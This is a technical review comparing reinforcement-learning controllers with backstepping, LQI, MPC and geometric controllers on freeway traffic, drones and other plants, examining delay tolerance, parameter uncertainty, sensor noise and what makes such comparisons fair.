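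A backstepping controller could also have adjusted to the lighter traffic, because it already measures the density along the whole road and could use those measurements to estimate the steady density and recompute its gains. Yu and colleagues mention an adaptive backstepping design for an unknown relaxation time, but they knew of none for an unknown steady density. PPO therefore had a practical advantage, since domain randomization offered a ready way to prepare it for several densities. But the scores compare a controller made for three densities with one made for a single density, so they are little evidence of whether learning a controller works better than deriving one.

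PPO did less well in the test with denser traffic, where the real density was 125 and the controllers acted at the entrance. The proportional controller let in more cars than the road could carry, and congestion built up. PPO slowed the build-up but did not stop it. Its reward rose at first and then fell, and the traffic never settled at the true steady state. PPO failed even though 125 was one of the three densities it was trained on.

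The broader training also had a cost. The policies trained on random densities did worse than the originals when the density really was 120.

### A thousand training episodes

Each PPO policy took about a thousand four-minute episodes to train, or about 67 hours of simulated traffic. After 100 episodes, the exit policy scored −615.5, worse than at the start and worse than constant flow, and it did not perform best until around episode 800. The policy for both ends made the traffic unstable at about episode 500. In such an episode, the density can exceed the maximum, which would mean a collision on a real road. When the density varied between episodes, some training runs did not converge.

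Yu and Krstic (2022), in *Comparison of Backstepping with Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this effort with backstepping, where a designer derives the controller once and it comes with a stability guarantee. In their 2024 survey of backstepping, Vazquez and colleagues similarly conclude that reinforcement learning is not a simple or fully safe replacement for model-based control. They write that learned traffic controllers can match backstepping with less computing time, but that training them on real traffic is impractical for models of this kind and may not converge. They base this on the study by Yu and colleagues, and Krstic is an author of both the study and the survey, so the survey is not independent confirmation.

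The danger of collisions matters only for training on a real road. In a simulator, a failed episode takes a few seconds of computing time, and nobody has to deploy the policy from episode 500. The more serious problem is that Yu and colleagues trained and tested PPO on the same Aw-Rascle-Zhang model they used to derive the controllers it was compared with, so neither kind of controller was tested with real drivers.

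According to *Mitigating Stop-and-Go Traffic Congestion with Operator Learning* (2024), a learned policy needs retraining for different parameters and traffic scenarios. The paper's own method keeps the backstepping design and uses a neural network only to reduce computing time.

### Cruise-control cars and a four-second delay

The second study adds the input delay. It uses the 1,000-metre freeway for which Qi and colleagues derived their delay compensator, where about 15% of the cars are cruise-control cars and traffic is moving at 11 km/h. Mo and colleagues compared PPO with that compensator and with an older controller that does not account for delay. Bekiaris-Liberis and Delis (2018) designed the older controller in *PDE-Based Feedback Control of Freeway Traffic Flow via Time-Gap Manipulation* and proved its stability with a Lyapunov function.

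The road has about 200 grid points, each of which needs its own time gap. Mo and colleagues expected that a network with so many outputs might not train successfully, so they gave PPO a much smaller task. At each step, the network observes the density, the speed and the last command at every point, and outputs three gains for the whole road. The new time gap at each point is then a weighted sum of three deviations at that point, those of the last command, the speed and the density. Mo and colleagues took this form from the backstepping controller and simplified it. PPO therefore had to tune a feedback law that already contained some of the designer's knowledge. (The printed formula seems to contain a mistake, because it omits the steady time gap and gives the density and speed terms the opposite signs to those in the backstepping law.)

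With a time step of 0.1 seconds, 40 commands are in transit to each point at any moment. PPO saw only the latest of them, so its observation did not have the Markov property. It probably worked anyway because this traffic changes slowly. The initial waves are 250 metres long and travel at 3.1 to 3.6 metres per second, so they move 12 to 14 metres during the delay, about 5% of their length. If the gains stay fairly steady, the 40 commands are nearly equal, and the latest one is a good approximation of the rest. This would no longer be true with shorter waves or a longer delay.

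Without a delay, PPO brought the density to its target much faster than the Lyapunov controller and used smaller commands, but the Lyapunov controller brought the speed to its target slightly faster. With the 4-second delay, the Lyapunov controller failed to stabilize the traffic. Backstepping and PPO both stabilized it at similar rates, with PPO doing better on density and backstepping on speed.

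It is not clear which part of PPO's design made it perform differently from the Lyapunov controller. PPO had both a past command and gains tuned with the delay present. The study didn't test PPO without the past command. It also didn't test the Lyapunov controller with lower gains, which might have tolerated the delay too.

The next table shows the reductions relative to uncontrolled traffic over 300 seconds. The last column contains the figures Qi and colleagues had published for the same backstepping design.

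| Measure | PPO (Mo and colleagues) | Backstepping (Mo and colleagues) | Backstepping (Qi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | −5.97% | −5.97% | −3.91% |
| Fuel | −5.80% | −5.80% | −3.76% |
| Discomfort | −84.3% | −87.1% | −92.1% |

The two studies' backstepping results differ more from each other than PPO differs from backstepping, even though both studies used the same road, inflow, delay and initial waves. The 2.8-percentage-point gap in comfort is therefore too small to rank the controllers. One known difference between the studies is the simulator's time step, which was 0.5 seconds for Qi and colleagues and 0.1 seconds for Mo and colleagues.

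Mo and colleagues also tested both controllers, which were designed for a 4-second delay, with actual delays of 3 and 5 seconds. The controllers performed about equally well at 3 seconds, and PPO settled the traffic slightly faster at 5 seconds. Qi and colleagues had earlier found that their controller remained stable at both delays. PPO's short memory may have helped, because PPO doesn't keep a list of past commands whose length could be wrong.

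Both controllers tolerate an error of one second, a quarter of the assumed delay, which is a useful margin. The tests did not include larger errors, so they do not show how large an error each controller can handle or which one fails first.

### A random share of cruise-control cars

The strongest claim for PPO comes from the last test, in which Mo and colleagues let the share of cruise-control cars, $\alpha$, vary according to a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 0.15. With the 4-second delay, backstepping failed to stabilize the traffic, while PPO stabilized it apart from slight oscillations. Mo and colleagues conclude that PPO is robust to parameter disturbances and backstepping is not.

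The Gaussian noise in this test affected a parameter of the plant. The controllers still received exact measurements, so the test covers randomly varying parameters but not sensor noise.

A share must lie between 0 and 1, but a normal distribution is unbounded. Zero is one standard deviation below the mean, so about 16% of the draws are negative. In the linearized equations, the effect of a time-gap command on speed is proportional to the share, $\alpha$. A negative share therefore reverses the effect, and a command to leave more space makes the traffic speed up.

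Lower values cause a further problem. The model combines the relaxation times of cruise-control cars (2 seconds) and human drivers (60 seconds) as

$$\frac{1}{\tau}=\frac{\alpha}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha}{60}.$$

At $\alpha=0.15$, this gives 11.2 seconds. The right-hand side is zero at $\alpha=-1/29$, or about −0.034, and negative below that, where about 11% of the draws fall. A negative relaxation time means that a car's speed moves away from the driver's desired speed. At $\alpha=-0.15$, for example, $\tau$ is −18 seconds, so a deviation in speed would grow by a factor of 2.7 every 18 seconds.

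The paper does not mention limiting the draws or state how often the simulator drew a new value. If it drew only one value per run, the outcome depended on whether that value was physically possible. However, the remaining oscillations under PPO suggest that the share kept changing during the run.

If the simulator drew a new share at every 0.1-second step, rapid changes in the terms that pull the cars toward their preferred speed would mostly average out, because those terms depend linearly on $\alpha$. But the speed of the upstream waves depends on the average time gap of all the cars. In the model, this gap passes through zero at the same critical value of −0.034, so the waves become arbitrarily fast close to that value.

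The simulator's grid has 5-metre cells, so it can represent wave speeds only up to 50 metres per second. At the steady density and time gap, about one draw in 180 would exceed this limit, or roughly three a minute. Such a draw does little harm when traffic is already smooth, but it can greatly amplify any remaining wave. A run might therefore fail because of one badly timed draw, and the plots would make the controller look unstable.

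Mo and colleagues' code may have cut off the impossible values. If so, the controllers were tested on a different distribution from the one in the paper, with a higher average share and less variation. Otherwise, part of the test measured how each controller performs in traffic that cannot exist.

The evidence is also very weak, because Mo and colleagues show only one run of each controller and give no failure rates. If each controller failed in half of its runs, there would still be a one-in-four chance of seeing PPO succeed and backstepping fail.

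### How far the result supports PPO

There are still reasons to take the result seriously. Mo and colleagues had trained this policy only with a share of 0.15 and a delay of 4 seconds, so the random share lay outside its training conditions. This makes it a harder test of PPO than the wrong densities in the first study. The backstepping controller was probably not a weak implementation either, because Mo and Qi had helped design it and co-wrote both papers.

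PPO might cope better with a wrong share because its law doesn't rely on a prediction. The backstepping controller predicts the traffic 4 seconds ahead and uses $\alpha$ in most of the coefficients for doing so, so a wrong share affects the whole prediction. PPO also explores during training by drawing its three gains at random. Multiplying the gains by some factor has much the same effect as multiplying the actuator's strength by it, and a varying share changes the actuator's strength. Mo and colleagues may thus have trained PPO for this disturbance without intending to. Running the trained policy against a range of constant shares would be an easy check of this explanation.

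Backstepping can handle some random parameters, so the general claim that it can't is too strong. *Mean-Square Exponential Stabilization of Mixed-Autonomy Traffic PDE System* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem much like the one already described for wave equations with randomly jumping parameters. In this case, the spacing of automated vehicles jumps at random, and the controller acts through ramp metering, without input delay. The average squared deviation of the traffic decays exponentially if the random spacing stays close enough to the assumed spacing on average. *Robust Boundary Stabilization of Stochastic Hyperbolic PDEs* (2023) proves the same kind of result for a general system of four coupled equations.

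Zhang and colleagues' theorem establishes that some tolerance exists, but they admit that the limit they can calculate for "close enough" is probably too small to be of practical use. In the test by Mo and colleagues, the share differed from its assumed value by 0.12 on average, or 80% of that value. A failure under such large variation is consistent with the theorem and doesn't show how backstepping would do if the share varied between, say, 10% and 20%.

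The test also did not include an adaptive model-based controller, such as the one in *Neural Operators for Adaptive Control of Freeway Traffic* (2024). A simple version might be enough here. The control centre sends commands to the cruise-control cars, so it should know roughly how many are on the road, and detectors in the pavement can count the other cars. It could then estimate the share of cruise-control cars and update $\alpha$ in the backstepping law every minute or so. This would not help if the share changed ten times a second, but on a real kilometre of freeway it changes only as cars enter and leave, and at 11 km/h a car takes more than five minutes to cover that distance.

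A better experiment would draw shares from a realistic range, vary them at a realistic rate and test every controller on the same few hundred random sequences. The controllers would include a backstepping controller with an updated share and a PPO policy trained on varying shares, and the experiment would report how often each one failed. It could run in the simulator that Mo and colleagues already have.

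## What do comparisons on other physical systems show?

Comparisons on other physical systems show no clear winner under delay either. In the broadest comparison below, the delay a controller tolerated depended mostly on how fast it responded, and much less on whether it was learned or model-based. The designer chooses that speed, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers tuned each controller. In a drone study that tuned both kinds by the same method, the advantage earlier papers claimed for learned controllers shrank considerably and reversed on some tasks.

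### Delay margins on a reactor, a spring and an underwater vehicle

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) tested four reinforcement-learning algorithms against a *linear quadratic regulator with integral action* (LQI). LQI adds the accumulated tracking error to the regulator's state. This accumulated error keeps changing the command until the output settles at its target.

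The learning algorithms are DDPG, PPO, TD3 and TD-MPC2. TD3 is a version of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. It also updates the actor less often than the critics. TD-MPC2 learns a compressed model of the plant from experience and uses it to plan a few steps ahead.

The three simulated plants are:

- a chemical reactor whose output first moves in the wrong direction after each change of command,
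- two masses joined by a spring, where the command pushes one mass and the controller has to position the other,
- the steering of an underwater vehicle, which is nonlinear.

The fourth plant is a real 27-gram drone. Every controller receives the full state and the accumulated error, and the reward for the learned policies is the negative of LQI's cost.

The next table gives each controller's rise time (the time the output takes to go from 10% to 90% of its target) and delay margin.

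| Controller | Reactor: rise time / delay margin | Spring: rise time / delay margin | Vehicle: rise time / delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQI | 3.9 s / 1.70 s | 1.4 s / 0.17 s | 2.3 s / 0.69 s |
| DDPG | 2.3 s / 1.61 s | 2.3 s / 0.25 s | 0.5 s / 0.35 s |
| TD3 | 1.7 s / 1.58 s | 2.5 s / 0.52 s | 0.3 s / 0.32 s |
| PPO | 0.9 s / 0.90 s | 1.9 s / 0.35 s | 1.3 s / 0.38 s |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.6 s / 0.70 s | 2.1 s / 0.48 s | 1.4 s / 0.42 s |

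LQI has the longest rise time and the largest delay margin on the reactor and the vehicle, and the shortest rise time and the smallest delay margin on the spring. On each plant, the delay margin increases with the rise time across all five controllers, except for DDPG on the spring. The proportional controllers for the valve showed the same relation. Agyei and colleagues conclude from the spring results that classical control copes better with parameter changes and TD3 with delays, but the rise times suggest a simpler explanation for the delay margins.

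LQI's speed depends on the weights in its cost function. The journal version of the study, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, explains that LQI used the same weights on every plant, 10 for each state and 1 for the command, to avoid tuning that would favour it. But the same weights can produce a fast loop on one plant and a slow loop on another, so using them everywhere doesn't make them neutral.

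Solving the LQI equations for the spring with the stated weights gives a delay margin of 0.23 seconds. Sampling every 0.1 seconds reduces this by about 0.05, to 0.18, close to the reported 0.17. Making the penalty on commands ten times as heavy would raise the margin to 0.39 seconds, or 0.34 with sampling, about the same as PPO's. The rise time would increase by only about 7%, assuming the target enters the control law only through the accumulated error. LQI's last place therefore depends on a weight that nobody tuned for the spring.

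The shared cost also doesn't give the controllers fully the same objective. LQI minimizes this cost exactly when a linear plant returns to rest, so no learned policy could do better on that task. But the tests moved the plant to a new target and held it there. The reward as printed penalizes every nonzero state and command, including those needed to stay at the target, so a policy trained on it has a different optimum from LQI. The study reports eleven performance measures but not the cost, so we can't tell which controller came closest to minimizing it.

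### Can a neural network have a gain margin?

On paper, LQI's gain margins are far larger than those of the learned policies. They are 40 decibels on the reactor, 21 on the spring and 25 on the vehicle, which correspond to factors of 100, 11 and 18. The learned policies have margins of 1.8 to 2.5 decibels on the reactor, 1.4 to 2.9 on the spring and 13 to 16 on the vehicle. On the first two plants, an actuator 40% stronger than expected would destabilize every one of them. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025), the paper by Sarhadi that supplied the study's measures, gives 6 decibels, a factor of two, as the usual minimum. (Only the spring's table labels its gain margins as decibels. The other two follow the unit in the study's list of definitions.)

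It is unclear how Agyei and colleagues obtained these figures. They define both margins through the transfer function of the open loop, and a neural network has no transfer function. There are at least three ways around this:

- linearize the network around a resting point,
- fit a linear model to recorded behaviour, as Siraskar did for the valve,
- increase the gain or the delay in simulation until the loop starts to oscillate.

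The 2025 version doesn't state which method it used. According to *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, experienced engineers test nonlinear systems at their operating points by changing the gain by 6 decibels or more.

The three methods can give different answers for the same network, because a network's gain depends on the size of the signal. For example, once a policy's command reaches its limit, a larger error no longer changes the command, so the effective gain falls. The margins also change with the operating conditions. TD3's delay margin on the vehicle was 0.32 seconds in the normal test and 0.11 seconds in a harder one. A single figure therefore describes a learned policy much less completely than it describes LQI. The study does not describe any run with an actual delay in the loop, which would have been the most direct check.

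Some of the other entries are inconsistent. Holding the reactor's output at 1 requires a command of 5.47/3.199 = 1.71, but LQI reportedly does so with no steady error and a peak command of 1.65. On the vehicle, LQI's rudder command never exceeds 0.5, yet the integral of its absolute value over the run is 11. If the run lasted the 25 seconds plotted, the command's average magnitude would be 0.44, although a vehicle on a steady heading needs almost no rudder. These discrepancies don't directly affect the margins, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences in the tables.

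### Noise, saturation and a real drone

Agyei and colleagues repeated the tests with measurement noise and a disturbance. Tracking worsened only slightly, with the squared error on the vehicle rising by 3% to 12%. The commands changed much more, as shown by the following figures for total command movement during a run.

| Controller | Spring, undisturbed → disturbed | Vehicle, undisturbed → disturbed |
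|---|---|---|
| LQI | 46 → 106 | 10 → 12 |
| DDPG | 21 → 109 | 44 → 141 |
| TD3 | 11 → 43 | 66 → 144 |
| PPO | 22 → 81 | 11 → 143 |
| TD-MPC2 | 19 → 87 | 20 → 150 |

On the vehicle, the rudder moved 13 times as much as before under PPO, but only 24% more under LQI. On the spring, where LQI was the fastest controller, its command movement more than doubled. Such movement wears out actuators even when the output looks smooth. TD3 had the least command movement on the spring but some of the most on the vehicle, so these figures don't rank the algorithms either.

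In a harder test on the vehicle, Agyei and colleagues increased the target tenfold, limited the rudder's angle and speed, and added noise, a disturbance and some dynamics that none of the controllers had been designed for. LQI's oscillations grew without bound. All four learned policies stayed stable, with overshoots of 20% to 58%, although they had not been trained under these conditions.

The study attributes LQI's failure to *windup*. While the rudder is at its limit, the vehicle can't turn fast enough to remove the error, so the accumulated error keeps growing. When the vehicle reaches its target heading, the controller still responds to that accumulated error and steers past the target. The rudder then reaches its opposite limit, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

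The standard remedy is *anti-windup*, which in its simplest form stops accumulating the error while the actuator is at its limit. The 2025 version describes no anti-windup for LQI, and calls the learned policies' ability to manage without it a paradigm shift. But the learned policies had some protection. According to the 2026 version, their output layer can only produce commands within a permitted range, so they trained with bounded commands from the start.

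The unfamiliar dynamics probably didn't make LQI fail. Their transfer function is $225/(s^2+12s+225)$, which delays slow signals by about $12/225 = 0.053$ seconds and amplifies a signal by at most 36%. LQI's reported margins on this plant are much larger, at 0.69 seconds of delay and a gain factor of 18. With anti-windup, LQI might well have passed the test. The test as run shows that an integrator without anti-windup is dangerous when an actuator saturates, which control engineers already knew.

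The drone experiment is useful because it tested the controllers on real hardware. They had to move a Crazyflie drone to a height of 0.5 metres, then 1.0, then back to 0.5. Agyei and colleagues trained the policies on a simple linear model of vertical motion.

| Controller | Rise time, simulated → real | Overshoot, real | Squared error, real | Command movement, simulated → real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
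| LQI | 0.23 → 0.30 s | 30% | 1.60 | 6.9 → 18.0 |
| DDPG | 0.20 → 0.64 s | 29% | 2.06 | 6.9 → 8.0 |
| TD3 | 0.25 → 0.62 s | 22% | 1.80 | 7.4 → 6.4 |
| PPO | 0.30 → 0.60 s | 24% | 2.00 | 4.0 → 4.3 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.21 → 0.80 s | 23% | 2.30 | 4.4 → 4.0 |

All five controllers kept the drone stable and reached the targets. The learned policies' rise times were two to four times as long as in simulation. LQI had the smallest squared error but the most overshoot, and its command moved more than twice as much as any other controller's. According to the study's text, command movement increased two- to threefold for all the algorithms on the real drone, but its figures show this increase only for LQI.

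The study reports one value per controller, without the spread or the number of flights, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. It also didn't deliberately delay the drone's commands. Agyei and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers' performance is not significantly better than that of simple state feedback. They see more promise in using reinforcement learning for higher-level decisions.

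### Cruise control with late commands

Model predictive control (MPC) is a stronger baseline than LQI. At every step, it uses the plant's equations to find the best sequence of commands from the current state over a fixed horizon, then applies only the first. In *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) compared MPC with DDPG on adaptive cruise control, where a car has to stay one second behind the car in front.

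Both controllers used the same three equations for the gap error, the speed difference and the acceleration. Their objectives gave equal weight to the gap error, the size of the command and the jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), and differed only in that DDPG's gave slightly less weight to later time steps. As a benchmark, Lin and colleagues calculated the best commands for each whole episode in advance.

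When the equations were exactly right, DDPG's cost was 5.8% above the benchmark, averaged over 75 starting states within its training range. MPC with a 5-second horizon matched the benchmark to within 0.1%. When another simulated car cut in, leaving the gap 10 to 20 metres too short, DDPG's excess cost rose to 17.2%, while MPC still matched the benchmark. DDPG had trained only on gap errors of up to 5 metres.

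MPC can be sensitive to the length of its horizon and slow to compute. In one test case, a horizon of 2.8 seconds gave a cost 2% above the benchmark, and shortening it to 2.7 seconds multiplied that cost by about 14. MPC also needed 182 seconds of computing per episode with the 5-second horizon, compared with 0.7 seconds for the network.

Lin and colleagues then delayed the commands without giving either controller any information about the delay. At delays of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, the controllers had similar costs. At 0.4 seconds, a typical value for trucks with combustion engines, MPC kept oscillating and its average cost was much higher, while DDPG settled at the target.

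This was a fair test of an unexpected delay, but a truck's designer would expect a delay of 0.4 seconds. MPC can account for a known delay by adding past commands to its state, in this case four. Lin and colleagues took the Prius's delay of 0.2 seconds from published road tests, yet left it out of both controllers' equations. The experiment therefore doesn't show how MPC would perform if the designer used what is known about the delay. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they also left robust versions of MPC out of the comparison.

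They suggest that DDPG tolerates modelling errors because its theory allows for random changes of state. This is not very convincing, because the training simulator was deterministic apart from a little exploration noise in the commands. A lower gain may be the better explanation. The cost function rises almost in proportion to the error, even for small errors, so the optimal response to them is abrupt. MPC computes that response precisely, whereas a small network can only approximate it with a smoother one. As with the valve, a gentler response to small errors would tolerate more delay. Measuring the slope of the trained policy near the target would test this explanation.

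A detailed simulation of a 2015 Toyota Prius, which included the 0.2-second delay and the engine's power limit, gave similar results. In three standard driving cycles, MPC's cost was between 7.5% and 52% higher than DDPG's, but MPC kept the gap more accurately in all three. In the most aggressive cycle, the car came at most 1.2 metres closer than intended under MPC and 2.2 metres under DDPG. MPC's higher cost came from abrupt acceleration, with a peak jerk of 13.7 in the highway cycle compared with 2.8 for DDPG. The overall cost doesn't settle which controller is better, because that may depend on whether passenger comfort or safety matters more.

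### Tuning both drone controllers the same way

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) examined the evidence for a belief many researchers held by 2025, that reinforcement learning tracks fast drone trajectories better than classical controllers do. Four of the learning papers it surveyed included a classical controller for comparison. None of the four tuned that controller for the objective used in the comparison or on the test trajectories, and none gave it full information about the upcoming trajectory. The learned policies were always tuned for the objective, and sometimes had the other two advantages as well.

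Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences. Their classical controller was a *geometric controller*, which uses the position error to calculate the acceleration and tilt the drone needs, then corrects the tilt in a second loop. Engineers usually set its eight adjustable gains by hand while the drone hovers. The researchers instead tuned them with an automatic search, using the same reward and the same kinds of trajectory as for PPO. Both controllers also received the next ten points of the trajectory.

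On a drone with a fixed arm, PPO's position error was 0.12 metres when it received future points on the trajectory and 0.41 metres when it didn't. By comparison, automatic tuning reduced the geometric controller's error from 0.17 to 0.14 metres. If a paper gives the future points only to its learned policy, their benefit could therefore be mistaken for a benefit of learning.

With equal preparation, PPO and the geometric controller performed similarly. Over 1,000 simulated trials, PPO scored 14.2 out of 15 on a plain drone and the geometric controller scored 13.4. With the arm attached, PPO scored 13.6 and the geometric controller scored 13.8. PPO recovered faster from an initial disturbance but kept a small steady error, while the geometric controller's error went to zero. Speed mattered when the drone had about 1.1 seconds to catch a ball, and PPO caught every ball while the geometric controller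 caught 37%. With two seconds, both caught nearly all of them.

Uncertain parameters increased PPO's lead. Kunapuli and colleagues varied the mass, inertia and thrust over a 20% range in 1,000 tests. Without training or tuning on varied drones, PPO's score on the plain drone fell by 0.9 and the geometric controller's by 1.4. Training PPO on varied drones recovered 0.2. Tuning the geometric controller on them recovered about as much, but tuning it over a 40% range made it worse. Its eight gains can't adapt to the drone being flown. An adaptive controller would estimate the mass in flight, but the study didn't include one.

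Another test reversed the ranking. Kunapuli and colleagues trained PPO in a simulator that left out two properties of real motors, the time they take to reach a commanded speed and their maximum speed, then included both in the test. PPO's position error rose to 0.86 metres and its score fell to 2.9. The geometric controller, tuned under the same simplification, had an error of 0.23 metres and scored 12.7. After training with realistic motors, PPO was slightly better again, with an error of 0.16 metres against the geometric controller's 0.18. The researchers think the policy trained without these properties had learned to switch its commands between extremes, which a real motor can't follow.

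Like a pure delay, the motor's lag makes commands take effect late. In this study an unexpected lag ruined the learned policy, whereas in Lin and colleagues' study the model-based controller suffered. In both cases, the controller that failed seems to have given the more abrupt commands, which again suggests that speed and gain matter more than whether the controller is learned.

All of these drone results come from simulation. More recently, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO controller in simulation and flew it on a real drone, a Crazyflie, without further tuning. It tracked figure-eight paths more accurately than a conventional PID controller, especially at high speed. This is good evidence that a learned controller can work on real hardware, but they compared it only with PID, so we don't know how a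 carefully tuned geometric controller would have performed.

### Backstepping against untuned learners

Comparisons can also put the learned controller at a disadvantage. *PDE Control Gym* (Bhan, Bian and colleagues, 2024) released a set of simulated plants governed by partial differential equations and tested PPO and SAC on them. It compared them with backstepping that used the exact equations on two of the plants, and with a numerical optimization method on the third, a fluid flow. The table shows average rewards over 50 test episodes, where higher is better.

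| Controller | Transport | Reaction and diffusion | Fluid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 246 | 299 | −7.9 |
| PPO | 172 | 293 | −5.4 |
| SAC | 184 | 229 | −17.8 |

The transport plant closely resembles a system with input delay. The command enters at one end of a pipe and takes one second to reach the other end, where the outflow feeds back along the whole pipe and makes the plant unstable. The controllers observe everything in the pipe, so the learned policies have the equivalent of an augmented state. Even so, backstepping scored a third higher than SAC and 43% higher than PPO, and the learned policies' commands oscillated. On the fluid flow, PPO beat the optimization method, which often got stuck in a local optimum.

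Bhan and colleagues trained PPO and SAC with a software library's default settings, while backstepping received the exact model. However, they designed the reward for the first two plants to help the learners, because the usual quadratic cost didn't train them successfully. Backstepping still came first on both plants, even though it doesn't try to maximize that reward. The tests used ideal conditions, with fixed plant parameters and no sensor noise, so they provide little evidence about robustness.

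The paper also gives results for two starting states of the transport plant, one ten times as large as the other. Under backstepping, the total deviation also rose tenfold, from 106 to 1,061, as expected of a linear controller on a linear plant. It rose by a factor of 4.5 under PPO and 1.9 under SAC. On the reaction-diffusion plant, PPO's deviation rose by a factor of 21. A test with one size of disturbance is therefore weak evidence of how a learned policy handles another, even when the plant is linear.

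The ranking can also depend on the measure. When the reaction-diffusion plant started from the larger state, SAC had a smaller total deviation than backstepping (9,624 against 12,754) but less than half the reward.

### What makes a comparison fair

Researchers should design both controllers to minimize the same cost function they use to score them, and they should report that cost. They should also separately report quantities that users care about, such as the smallest gap between two cars, since a weighted sum can hide them. For delay tolerance, they should also compare controllers at the same rise time or plot each one's delay margin against its speed.

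The designer of the model-based controller should have access to all the information that goes into the learned controller's training simulator. If a policy trains on delays between 3 and 5 seconds, for example, the designer should know that range and be free to choose a controller for it. The same applies to motor lag, future targets and actuator limits. A fair test of how the controllers handle unexpected faults uses a fault that neither side prepared for.

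Tuning learned and model-based controllers with equal effort doesn't mean giving them equal settings, as LQI's fixed weights on the spring show. A practical rule would be to give both the same number of simulated tuning trials and the same objective. Researchers also need to count failed training attempts. The results for the learned policies in the 2026 version of Agyei and colleagues' study come from the best of five training runs, which on average would rank at about the 83rd percentile of all possible runs. Lin and colleagues used the best of three. Using the best run is reasonable if a designer would also train several policies and keep the best, but the paper should report the other runs so that readers can see how reliable the training is.

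A test of delay should include a controller that compensates for delay, a test of saturation should include one with anti-windup, and a test of uncertain parameters should include a robust or adaptive controller. None of the four main studies here did this in its robustness tests. The freeway study with delayed commands did include a delay compensator, but not an adaptive one.

Researchers should do many runs, varying the starting state, the size of the disturbance, the noise and the training seed, and report failures as well as averages. If a controller has no failures in 50 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, at the 95% confidence level. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the limit is 0.3%. Both limits apply only to the conditions from which the researchers drew the runs.

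| Study | Same objective | Same information | Equal tuning | Robust, adaptive or delay-compensating rival | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agyei and colleagues | In form only | Yes | No, fixed weights for LQI | No | One result per controller |
| Lin and colleagues | Nearly | Yes, but the known delay was left out | Roughly | No | 75 starting states |
| Kunapuli and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1,000 trials |
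| Bhan and colleagues | No | No, exact model for backstepping | No, default settings for the learners | Not needed, no robustness test | 50 episodes |

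## What does sensor noise do to each kind of controller?

Any controller, model-based or learned, passes sensor noise to the actuator in proportion to its gain. A lower gain or a filter reduces the unwanted motion this causes but slows or delays the response. The standard model-based design for noisy measurements balances noise against performance optimally, yet it can fail if the plant's gain is 1% higher than assumed. A policy trained on the same objective can have nearly the same weakness.

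### Filtering noise uses up delay tolerance

A low-pass filter replaces the measurement with a running average. If its time constant is $T$ seconds, it divides the size of a ripple of frequency $\omega$ by $\sqrt{1+(\omega T)^2}$ and makes the ripple lag by $\arctan(\omega T)$. For slow ripples this lag is close to $\omega T$, the lag of a pure delay of $T$ seconds, so the filter reduces fast noise but also acts much like an extra delay.

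The unstable plant $\dot X = X + U$ with the feedback $U=-2X$ tolerates a delay of up to 0.605 seconds. If the controller acts on a filtered measurement instead, the loop obeys $T\ddot X + (1-T)\dot X + X = 0$ and is stable only if $T$ is below one second. For noise with equal power at all frequencies, the variance of the command is proportional to

$$\frac{1+T}{T(1-T)}.$$

| Filter time constant | Noise in the command (0.1 s filter = 100%) | Remaining delay margin |
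|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 100% | 0.51 s |
| 0.2 s | 78% | 0.44 s |
| 0.41 s | 69% | 0.30 s |
| 0.8 s | 96% | 0.10 s |
| 0.9 s | 131% | 0.05 s |

Lengthening the filter reduces actuator motion up to 0.41 seconds. Beyond that, the filter's lag makes the loop oscillate, which adds more motion than the filter removes. The delay margin has already halved by that point. A designer who expects a delay of 0.4 seconds can use a filter of only about 0.2 seconds on this plant.

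### Backstepping with filtered commands

Backstepping is especially sensitive to noise when the plant is a chain of variables, because each step uses the rate of change of the previous step's command. Differentiation multiplies the amplitude of a ripple by its frequency, so noise with an amplitude of 0.001 at 1,000 radians per second has an amplitude of 1 after one differentiation and 1,000 after two.

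*Command-filtered backstepping* takes the rate of change from a low-pass filter instead. A filter with a time constant of 0.01 seconds multiplies a ripple by at most 100. The filtered command lags behind the intended one, so the designer adds signals that compensate for the filter's effect on the tracking errors. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) describes this method.

*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) compared the basic and command-filtered versions on a simulated hypersonic aircraft. Both used neural networks to estimate unknown parts of the plant during flight. With noisy measurements, both held the altitude well, but the basic version passed much more of the noise to the elevator. The command-filtered version also had significantly lower mean absolute errors in tracking and in the networks'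 estimates.

Without noise, the basic and filtered versions had similar errors at the same learning rate. After an actuator fault, the basic version damped the oscillations faster, which Emami and colleagues attribute to the filter's lag. They also tried a switching differentiator in place of the filter. It made the elevator chatter, and even without noise its mean estimation error for the pitch-rate equation was 0.178, compared with 0.118 for basic backstepping.

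The filter also weakens what the designer can prove. When Asadi and Sharma add one to their backstepping controller for delayed commands, exponential convergence becomes convergence to within a bound proportional to the filter's time constant, $T$. A shorter time constant tightens this bound but raises the filter's maximum noise amplification, $1/T$.

### Estimating the state with a Kalman filter

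A low-pass filter lags because it smooths out every fast change, including those the controller itself has caused. The *Kalman filter* avoids this by using the plant's equations. It keeps an estimate $\hat x$ of the state and updates it by

$$\dot{\hat x} = A\hat x + Bu + L(y - C\hat x).$$

The first two terms update the estimate to follow the plant's predicted response to the known command $u$. The last term corrects the estimate using the difference between the measurement $y$ and the measurement predicted from the estimate. If the model is correct, the estimate follows the effect of each command without lag.

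The gain $L$ determines how strongly the filter corrects its estimate using the sensor reading. For $\dot X = X+U$, the best value is $L = 1+\sqrt{1+W/V}$, where $W$ is the intensity of the random disturbances acting on the plant and $V$ is the intensity of the sensor noise. $L$ falls toward 2 when the sensor is very noisy, and rises to about 11 when the disturbances are 100 times as intense as the sensor noise.

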